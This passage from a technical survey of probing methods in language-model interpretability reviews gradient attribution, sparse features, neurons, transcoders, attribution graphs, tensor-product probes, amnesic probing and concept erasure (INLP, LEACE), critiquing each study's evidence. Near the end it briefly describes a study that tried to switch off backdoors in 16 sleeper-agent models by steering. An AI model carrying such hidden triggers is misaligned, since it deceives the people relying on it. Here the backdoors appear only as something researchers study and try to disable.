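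Let ζ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between the activations in a dataset, h₁ one of those activations, and F(h) the model's output. The function F(h) + ζ·(h − h₁) gives exactly the same output as F on every example in the dataset, but a different output once someone pushes the activation along ζ. Correlations, differences in means and probe weights are therefore identical for the two functions, so none of them can predict the effect of the push. The model's gradient can, because it measures the slope directly. For an edit Δ, the predicted effect is the average of

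Δ·∇F(h)

and for the removal of a feature, Δ is −fᵢdᵢ.

Across four combinations of model and SAE, this quantity correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where the removal had any effect. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of those cases. That is worse than guessing, possibly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens.

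Tiwari and colleagues had much less success with gradients, since the features with the largest slopes flipped only 5.4% of answers. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues multiply the slope by the size of the edit, which for a removal includes how strongly the feature fires, while Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by slope alone. Alignment and slope both mislead because neither includes how strongly a feature fires.

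A more general worry is that convincing features can come from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes and SAEs have both produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and standard software identified brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. Anyone who decomposes a probe should therefore run the same decomposition on a randomly initialised model, to see how much of the explanation appears without training.

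### Neurons as an alternative

If the trouble lies in the dictionary, one could use the parts that the model already has. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Let neuron j have activation aⱼ and output vector vⱼ. Since the residual stream is a running total, a probe's score, leaving out normalisation steps, is

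w·h + b = Σ aⱼ(w·vⱼ) + (contributions from attention and the initial vector) + b

where the sum runs over the neurons in every layer up to the probe. This has the same form as the SAE decomposition, but without a reconstruction error. Its obvious drawbacks are that attention's contribution remains in one piece and that the sum is very long. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so a probe at layer 16 would have about 229,000 neuron contributions.

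Several studies in 2026 weakened the old objection that neurons are too muddled to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that a model's computations can be described with as few MLP neurons as SAE features. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. (Each neuron has two poles, because its activation can be positive or negative.) Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be before it is ignored.

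Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of those activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test. Ma and colleagues' features would also have looked good on that test, but they failed on adversarially chosen text.

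Anthropic's work makes the strongest case for using neurons to interpret probes, because it looks at what neurons output as well as when they fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. Its output is what matters to a probe, since w·vⱼ depends only on the output vector.

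Not everyone accepts the change of view. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the new view more specifically, by repeating Tigges and colleagues' silencing test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

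The number of neurons matters for probes because nobody could make sense of a score that came from ten thousand of them, even if each had one clear job. An SAE gives a short list of features but may miss much of the score. Neurons account for all of the MLPs' share, but the list may be too long to use. Its length is easy to measure for a particular probe by ranking the neurons by the difference in their average contributions to the two classes and counting how many it takes to reach, say, 80% of the gap between the classes.

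## Tracing the computation that makes a probe respond

Splitting a probe's score into features or neurons shows how much each one contributes, but not how the model computed them from the prompt. That requires tracing the computation back through the layers. The MLPs are the main obstacle because they are nonlinear, so how much one feature affects a later one through an MLP depends on everything else in the input.

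### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by training a sparse substitute for each MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and approximates its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder's equations and sparsity penalty are like those of a sparse autoencoder, but a transcoder reproduces the MLP's output for the activation it receives, rather than the activation itself.

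Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. Since the residual stream is a running total, feature i in an early layer contributes directly to feature j in a later layer by

zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The strength zᵢ depends on the prompt, but dᵢ·eⱼ is fixed once the transcoders are trained. SAE features on either side of an MLP have no fixed connection, so a link that researchers find on one prompt may not hold on another. Researchers can also use the fixed weights to work out what a feature detects without looking at any example texts. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the vocabulary items with the strongest direct connections were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects surnames, mainly Polish ones.

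### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

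An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt produce one number, such as the logit of the next word. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add its errors back so that the activations match the original model's exactly.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The input to each feature is now a weighted sum of earlier features, token vectors and error terms.
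4. Work backwards from the target number, giving each connection a value equal to the earlier feature's strength times the weight between the two.
5. Delete the nodes and connections that have little influence on the target.

The last step typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at features that promote "DAG".

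These graphs are best treated as hypotheses. Because step 3 freezes attention, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next word as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but far from exact.

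### Replacing the next word with a probe

Researchers usually start these graphs from likely next words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses enough words to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. But a model can represent something that the next word doesn't express. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult and then continues neutrally, perhaps with the word "removed". A graph for "removed" might not show how the model recognised the insult.

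They therefore made the probe's score the target, which requires little change to the method. Apart from normalisation, a word's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with that word's output vector, and a probe's score has the same form. Tracing can therefore start from the probe's layer, with the probe direction replacing the output vector. They built the graphs with cross-layer transcoders and software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

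The main experiments traced four probes in Gemma-2-2B, each with 5,000 examples per class.

| Concept | Positive examples | Negative examples | Layer | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences | The same sentences, detoxified | 22 | 90.0 |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 21 | 80.1 |
| Reasoning | Multi-step questions from HotpotQA | Single-fact questions from TriviaQA | 15 | 87.6 |
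| Truthfulness | True statements | False statements | 14 | 88.2 |

They chose layers where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, on the theory that the model computes the concept there and isn't just passing it on from earlier layers.

The accuracies in the table are for different directions from the ones the graphs explain. Palit and colleagues traced the plain difference in means, but measured accuracy after multiplying it by an inverse covariance matrix. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, they traced the pattern and scored the filter, and these can be almost perpendicular. The graphs therefore explain the average shift between the classes, which is arguably more interesting, but they don't explain a classifier that is 90% accurate.

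### What the four probes responded to

To find the important features, the team built graphs for 100 prompts per concept and used regression to predict each prompt's probe score from which features its graph contained.

For toxicity, two features in the first layer contributed most to the predicted score. One activates on insults about people's mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half of the prompts, and either one shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at layer 10.

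Palit and colleagues had expected the toxicity data to isolate the intent to harm, since both sentences in a pair have the same topic. But detoxifying a sentence largely means removing the rude words, so the two sentences differ mainly in vocabulary, and we should expect a probe trained on them to respond to slurs. Such a probe isn't entirely wrong, since slurs are a large part of what people mean by toxicity, but I would expect it to flag the harassment report and miss a politely worded threat.

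For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of the 100 graphs and fired about equally strongly on positive and negative reviews, so it can't help separate them. The regression recorded only whether a feature was present, so this feature's weight depends on how the 13 prompts without it happened to score. The same first-layer feature is described as a slur detector in the toxicity graphs but as responding to the style of film reviews here, so at least one description must be incomplete. Other features fired on superlatives, or on words for surprise, regret and suspicion. Together the features explained at most 23% of the variance in the sentiment scores, perhaps because a review's sentiment depends on negation and metaphor, which a list of present or absent features misses.

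The clearest reasoning feature appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-step questions and none of the single-fact ones. It activates on comparisons such as "formal or casual". Each class of question came from a single dataset, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, so the probe may be detecting the phrasing of HotpotQA questions.

For truthfulness, one of the strongest features fires on place names. Palit and colleagues call it a falsehood detector and suggest that it responds to mismatches between cities and countries. But true statements about cities also contain place names, and the paper doesn't report that the feature fires more on the false ones. The statements came from three datasets, including one on cities and one on Spanish words. If the city statements had lower scores on average, a feature that only recognised city statements would predict the score without helping to tell true from false.

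In all four cases, the features reflect how the data was assembled at least as much as the concept, so tracing is useful for checking a dataset. The results also suggest that a few features can explain some concepts better than others. Toxicity often depends on a single word, which one feature can detect, while the truth of a statement depends on how its words combine.

### Removing the features behind the probe or the next word

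Palit and colleagues then built two graphs for each of 50 prompts per concept, one leading to the probe's score and one to the next word. They sorted the features into those found only in the probe's graph, only in the next word's graph, and in both, then removed each group in turn. The table gives the probe's average score and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose most likely next word changed.

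| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Word-only features removed | Shared features removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The reasoning scores were negative on every test prompt, so a weaker signal appears there as a rise towards zero.

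Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If damage to one part of the brain impairs speech but not comprehension, and damage to another part does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separable circuits in language models.

The experiment is weak evidence that the probe and the next-word prediction use largely separate circuits, because of how the groups of features were chosen. Probe-only features are those that the graphs rate as important for the probe and unimportant for the next word. If the graphs are accurate, removing these features should lower the probe's score without changing the next word. The result is therefore a good check on the graphs, but a model with heavily overlapping circuits could also produce it, as long as each graph had some features of its own. The only control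 was the unedited model. Removing the same number of random features would have shown how easily the next word changes.

The shared features are more informative about overlap, and they count against the conclusion. Removing them changed the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features did for every concept except sentiment, although the two groups were similar in size. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score by 38.9 points, and removing the probe-only ones lowered it by 12.0. Even removing the probe-only features changed the next word in 25% of the truthfulness prompts. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that truthfulness partly shares its circuit with generation, but their summary that the two circuits are "causally non-overlapping" doesn't fit their table.

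Part of the result may also follow from the order of the layers. A feature in a layer after the probe can change the next word but not the probe's score, because the model has already computed the activation that the probe reads. If the word-only groups include such features, removing those features could not have changed the score. The results for Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the groups do include them, since with a truthfulness probe at layer 1 there were about 359 word-only features and only 11 probe-only ones.

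That truthfulness probe was 55.2% accurate, barely above chance. Removing its 11 features left the score essentially unchanged, while removing the word-only features changed the next word in every case. Because the probe hardly detects truth, these results can't show that the model represents truth separately from stating it. Llama's sentiment probe was only 63.0% accurate, and removing its probe-only features moved the average score further from zero, from −0.47 to 2.40. The toxicity result replicated, with the score falling from 0.43 to −0.10 and no change in the next word.

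The choice of output matters even more. After "The capital of Japan is Osaka.", the most likely next word hardly depends on whether the sentence is true, so a truth probe's score and the next word should have mostly different causes. But when Tiwari and colleagues had a model answer "True" or "False", removing the features that best reproduced a truth probe's score changed some of the answers. A feature can also affect words further on. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates the influence of training on a feature into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. The model computes a pre-cached feature at one position because it helps with predictions at later ones. For example, recognising an insult might leave a model's next word unchanged but alter the rest of its reply. A test that measured only the next word would then suggest that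 the model recognised the insult but did not use that information.

Palit and colleagues also describe making the four concept directions perpendicular to each other by removing from each one the parts it shared with those before it. This procedure produces perpendicular directions whatever the model does, so the largest cosine afterwards, 0.069, is not evidence about the model's own geometry, although they treat it as such. The procedure also affects what each probe reads, though it doesn't bear on whether probes and outputs are separate. If toxicity and sentiment share a component for hostile language, for example, whichever direction came second would lose it.

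### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

The graphs for accurate probes differ from those for inaccurate ones. For toxicity, a few features have most of the influence at the layers where the probe does well, and those features fire more strongly. Palit and colleagues summarised each graph with 35 such measurements, averaged them over the prompts for each concept and layer, and trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the probe's accuracy. On held-out combinations of concept and layer, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance.

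The baseline predicted each layer's average accuracy across the concepts, and its correlation was only 0.08. It is easy to beat because it makes the same prediction for all four concepts, although some are much easier to decode than others. Subtracting each concept's average accuracy raised the baseline's correlation to 0.59 and the graph-based prediction's to 0.93. That is still a large gap, but the test has another weakness. The held-out point might be toxicity at layer 13 when the training data included toxicity at layers 12 and 14. From the middle layers onwards, the graphs of neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features, and accuracy usually changes gradually with depth. The graph-based predictor could therefore do well by identifying the concept and the approximate layer.

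Holding out a whole concept avoids this. In Gemma, the correlation for sentiment and reasoning was 0.93–0.95 under this test, which is better evidence that the shape of the graph matters. In Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48, so the relationship may hold only in Gemma. Palit and colleagues propose using graph structure as a "probe-free" measure of how well a model has encoded a concept, but each graph starts from a probe direction, and finding that direction requires labelled data.

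### Building a probe from a theory of the representation

Tracing starts with a probe and looks for the computation that makes it respond. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) instead starts with a theory of how activations store information and derives the probe from it.

If an activation were just the sum of one vector per word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would give the same activation. A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, avoids this by binding each word, or filler, to a role such as subject or object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The product f rᵀ is a grid containing every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. For the first sentence, the sum of the grids is

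E = f_actor r_subjectᵀ + f_see r_verbᵀ + f_chef r_objectᵀ

and the theory is that the activation is a linear function of it, h = W vec(E) + b, where vec writes the grid as one long vector.

Recovering the subject requires a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the other role vectors. Then Eu = f_actor, because the other terms vanish. Suppose there are only two roles, with r_subject = (1, 0) and r_object = (1, 1). Then u = (1, −1), which differs from r_subject because it has to cancel the object, and a filter differs from a pattern for the same reason.

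The full probe undoes b and W, applies u, and compares the result with the vector of every possible filler:

scores = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺(h − b)

Here F contains the filler vectors, W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, and uᵀ ⊗ I applies u to the grid after it has been flattened into a vector. Every step is linear, so the result is an ordinary linear probe.

Zhang and McCoy learned the vectors and W by fitting the formula to real activations, using the known words and roles. The constructed probes therefore depend on labelled data, though they need no classifier training. Every sentence had the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The table compares the constructed probes with trained ones on three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

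| Model | Word to identify | Trained probe (%) | Constructed probe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| ModernBERT | Verb | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Verb | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Object | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Subject | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Verb | 100.0 | 100.0 |
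| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Object | 99.9 | 98.3 |

Guessing the subject would succeed about 1.3% of the time, so the theory captures most of what a probe needs. Unlike a set of separately trained probes, the theory also implies that the probes for subject and object recover the same 77 filler vectors and differ only in the role they unbind. To test this, Zhang and McCoy excluded from the fitting data every sentence with certain nouns as subject and certain others as object. The formula still explained 95% of the variance in the embeddings of those sentences, compared with 97% for combinations that appeared in the fitting data.

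The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones failed. In a small recurrent network that reverses sequences of six numbers, the trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and the constructed probe 57.3%. The network reversed every sequence correctly, so it must have stored the number in a form that neither probe could read well.

Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two kinds of probe use the same direction, so comparing their weights would have been a stronger test. The subject is also always the second word of the sentence, so the "subject" role could just as well be a position. The formula explains 64–74% of the variance in ordinary language models' activations at the final full stop, compared with at least 90% for the embedding models. To extend the method to truth or deception, someone would first have to propose the roles and fillers.

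### Predicting activations from known properties

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual direction of probing with an encoding probe, which uses ridge regression to predict activations from a list of properties. For a single yes/no property, regression without the penalty would give the difference between the mean activations with and without the property. The encoding probe therefore estimates how activations vary with a property (a pattern) rather than how to read the property from them (a filter), as an ordinary probe does. With several properties, the encoding probe estimates what each one adds when the others are held fixed.

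Error is measured as unexplained variance, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 when the properties predict nothing. A property's own contribution is the rise in unexplained variance when the regression is refitted without it. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.60 with all properties, 0.63 without grammar, 0.70 without word meaning and 0.80 without either. Grammar's own contribution is then 0.03 and word meaning's is 0.10. Removing both adds 0.20, so the remaining 0.07 is variance that either could explain.

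Shen and colleagues first applied this to wav2vec2, a transformer trained on recorded speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds and acoustic properties such as pitch each contributed more than speaker identity at every layer, so the higher accuracy for speakers does not mean that the model mainly represents who is speaking.

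The contrast was sharpest in the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing speaker identity from the regression left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet an ordinary probe could still identify the sounds there well above the baseline. A probe needs only a direction in which the property stands out from the noise, so a property that shifts activations slightly along a direction with very little noise is easy to decode even though it accounts for almost none of the variance. The size of a property's contribution also doesn't show whether the model uses it, since later layers could amplify a small signal.

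Their second experiment separated grammar from vocabulary, which are hard to tell apart with ordinary probes because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. In both BERT and the speech models, word vectors contributed more than grammatical properties, but removing the grammatical properties still increased the error. Shen and colleagues conclude that vocabulary doesn't fully explain why grammar is decodable. But their grammatical properties included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, and BERT receives position as input, so some of the contribution credited to grammar could come from position alone. The fixed word vectors also identify each word only roughly, so grammatical labels may supply some information about vocabulary that the vectors lack.

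Comparisons between properties depend on how many numbers describe each one. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution to predicting wav2vec2's activations fell to about 57% of its original size, and to 29% with 10 numbers. The researchers therefore trusted comparisons of the same property across models more.

The same design could test the truth probes from earlier studies by predicting activations from truth, negation, topic and the probability of the text together. This would need data in which these properties vary separately. If every true statement were also the more probable one, removing either truth or probability from the regression would not make its predictions worse, because the regression could use the other instead.

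## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's accuracy does not measure whether the model uses the property the probe detects, so researchers have to look at the model's behaviour. They can compare that behaviour with the probe's accuracy, or change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Accurate probes alongside wrong answers

If models relied on the grammatical structure that probes find, we might expect models with better grammar probes to make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their three probes learns a matrix B that turns the activations of two words into a distance,

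‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

and training makes this distance match the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that one can rebuild from the distances. The judgements came from BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs. A model judges a pair correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

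The probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, after adjusting for sample size, and the other two probes did no better. The only significant correlations were for agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Even those are doubtful, because a control probe for similarity in word meaning also correlated strongly with one of BLiMP's grammatical tests. For some sentence pairs, a single link in the tree, such as the one between subject and verb, should decide the judgement. The probe's result for this link and the model's judgement of the pair were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time.

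With 32 models, the comparison can't rule out a modest relationship between probe scores and BLiMP scores. The best estimate was that models scoring ten points higher on the probe score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and the p-value implies a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 3 points. The result also doesn't show that models ignore syntax, since they may represent it in a form other than the parse trees the probes were trained on.

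In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked at individual wrong answers. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, with hundreds of filler tokens after each assignment. The model then had to say which word belonged to the first key. On trials with 256 filler tokens where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 possible words.

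They describe such errors as information that is "present but not used". If V is the right answer, H the activation and Y the model's answer, the share of the available information that the model uses is

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

A probe gives a lower bound on I(V; H), so if its predictions contain more information about V than the model's own answers do, η is below 1.

The 2% baseline makes the result look stronger than it is. The prompt mentions only two of the candidate words, so a probe that detected only those words could get half the answers right by guessing between them. It could do better by learning to exclude the word that the model is about to say. The final activation may therefore record both words without recording which key each belongs to. Restating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers at 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. But Karim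 and colleagues say that restating it increases the available information, so the improvement isn't evidence that the information was there before.

### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model does its task worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They removed grammatical properties from the final layer, just before the model chooses a word, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

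1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the component of every activation along the classifier's weights, h ← h − (w·h / |w|²)w. With several classes, there is one such w for each.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until the classifier is no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing a property's directions could lower word-prediction accuracy just because any edit does damage. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

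The table gives the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was about 94% before any directions were removed. All columns except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy with labels restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
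| Grammatical relation, such as "subject" | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% that comes from always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. This is good evidence that BERT doesn't use the information at this point, because the output layer reads the edited activation directly and has no other input. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal,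 but six properties are too few to establish this.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. An activation in this BERT model has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the model had to predict hidden words, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the activation's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the removal was targeted or random.

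### When a linear probe has nothing left to find

INLP needs so many directions because it removes filters, the directions used to detect a property, rather than patterns, the directions along which the property shifts activations. In the earlier example with h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, where c is the concept and n is noise, the perfect probe was (1, −1). Removing the component along it leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2). A new probe can still detect the concept from this with an AUROC of about 0.59, so INLP would then remove (1, 1) as well, erasing both the concept and n.

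Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear probe cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for the usual losses, including the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises.

One direction of the proof generalises the argument about Sahoo and colleagues' residuals. If the averages are equal, a convex loss is lowest when w = 0, so the best prediction is the same for every input.

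For the other direction, let π be the share of positive examples and start from the best constant guess, with w = 0 and a predicted probability of π. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w is then

−π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is zero only if the averages are equal. Otherwise, a small step along the difference in means reduces the loss.

A removal can satisfy the theorem and still leave a threshold that classifies better than chance, because the theorem is about loss, not accuracy. Suppose three positive examples have activations −1, −1 and 2, and three negative examples have activations 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the activation zero weight, yet the rule "positive if below zero" classifies four of the six correctly.

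Many edits make the averages equal. The simplest is mean projection, which removes the component along the difference in means. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear edit that makes them equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes, the formula in Belrose and colleagues' paper reduces to

r(h) = h − a · [w·(h − m)] / (w·a), with w = Σₕ⁻¹a

where a is the difference in means, Σₕ the covariance of the activations and m their average. LEACE therefore uses the filter w to measure how strongly the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern a. The table applies the three methods to two activations that differ only in the concept, with n = 0.5.

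| Method | (1.5, 0.5), concept present | (−0.5, 0.5), concept absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the probe direction | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| LEACE | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Mean projection and LEACE both make the two activations identical. But mean projection also deletes the noise in h₁, which might be another feature the model needs, while LEACE subtracts only c.

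### How much damage comes from the method

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, and the other two methods removed one per class, or 12 to 45. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in per cent after each removal and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before removal was again 94.1%.

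| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so by the method's own rule it gives no evidence that BERT uses them. The other methods do give such evidence, but their effects are far smaller. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. The original conclusion that BERT uses grammar to predict words seems right, but most of the original effect came from the removal method.

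Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags mainly reduced accuracy on function words. With either mean projection or LEACE, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 percentage points, while accuracy on verbs didn't fall. This makes sense if the meaning of a noun or verb is usually enough to identify it without its grammatical category. However, the counts for individual categories appear to be small.

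The random control is also too easy to beat. Forty-five random directions in a 768-dimensional space contain about 6% of an activation's variance on average, while 45 directions between class averages may contain much more. Removing the class-average directions could therefore do more harm just because the edit is larger. A fairer control would remove an unrelated property that accounts for as much variance.

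Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised a more general objection to removal in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). They proved that a probe will probably use other features even if the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing what the probe reads can then leave some of the concept in place and destroy information the task needs, as happened with (1, −1) above. The objection applies to methods that remove a trained classifier's weights, and less to LEACE, which works from the class averages.

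*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby et al., 2025) measures whether interventions are complete (they fully change the representation of the target property) and selective (they leave other properties alone). Every method tested had a tradeoff between the two. Nonlinear interventions were nearly always more reliable than linear ones, which is a reason to doubt that linear removal is enough. But measuring completeness requires another probe, so it can only detect remnants that this probe can read.

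### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a property from the activations tests whether it is necessary for the output, while steering tests whether adding it is sufficient to change the output, and neither result implies the other.

Suppose a model stores a concept twice, as c₁ and c₂, and a later layer uses whichever is larger. Removing either copy alone changes nothing because the other remains, so neither is necessary even though the model uses the concept. When the concept is absent, raising either copy from zero changes the output. Now suppose a model refuses a request only if it detects both harm and serious intent. Removing the harm feature stops the refusals, so the feature is necessary. Adding it to a joke doesn't cause a refusal, because serious intent is still missing.

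A model may use a direction even if steering along it fails to change the model's behavior. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from Anthropic's sleeper-agent questions, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. The result shows only that the direction is not sufficient to control the backdoors.

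Both properties also depend on where and how one tests them. A feature may be necessary at layer 10 but unnecessary at layer 20, once the layers in between have read it. It may matter for questions about cities but not for arithmetic. A claim that a model uses a direction should therefore specify the layer, token position, inputs and measured output.

### A scholar of the year 1500

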